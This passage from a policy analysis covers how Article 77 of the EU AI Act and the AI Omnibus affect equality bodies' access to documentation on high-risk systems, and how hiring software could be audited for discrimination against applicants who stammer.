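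Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies and similar authorities access to documents about high-risk systems in any sector. EDF explains that before the AI Omnibus, these bodies could ask a provider or deployer directly, but they must now go through the market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance with the Act. The authority must act without undue delay and obtain the documents if necessary. EDF fears that it will delay or filter requests, since it may be short of staff and knows more about product safety than about discrimination.

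The loss is smaller for hiring than for other uses, because the Omnibus leaves the bodies' powers under other laws untouched. An equality body that investigates interview software can still rely on its rights under Directive 2024/1499. In lending or benefits cases, it may have only Article 77. The documents would describe how the provider tested the system but might not include applicants' results. The 2024 text of Article 77 lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents are insufficient, and a holding body's recordings would suit such a test.

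Some organisations may avoid Article 77 by denying that they use AI. In *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, written for the Council of Europe, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) warn that public bodies might misread the Act's definition of AI to exclude their automated systems, and urge equality bodies to interpret it broadly. They also recommend using the EU's database of high-risk systems to find out where such systems are in use.

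An inquiry usually looks at one employer over one period, whereas a repeated audit needs disability labels from every hiring round. If an equality body asks for the labels two years after a round, it will find that most applicants who stammer never gave one to anyone. Member states could prevent this cheaply by requiring employers that use high-risk hiring software to show every applicant the holding body's link and to keep applicants' codes with their scores.
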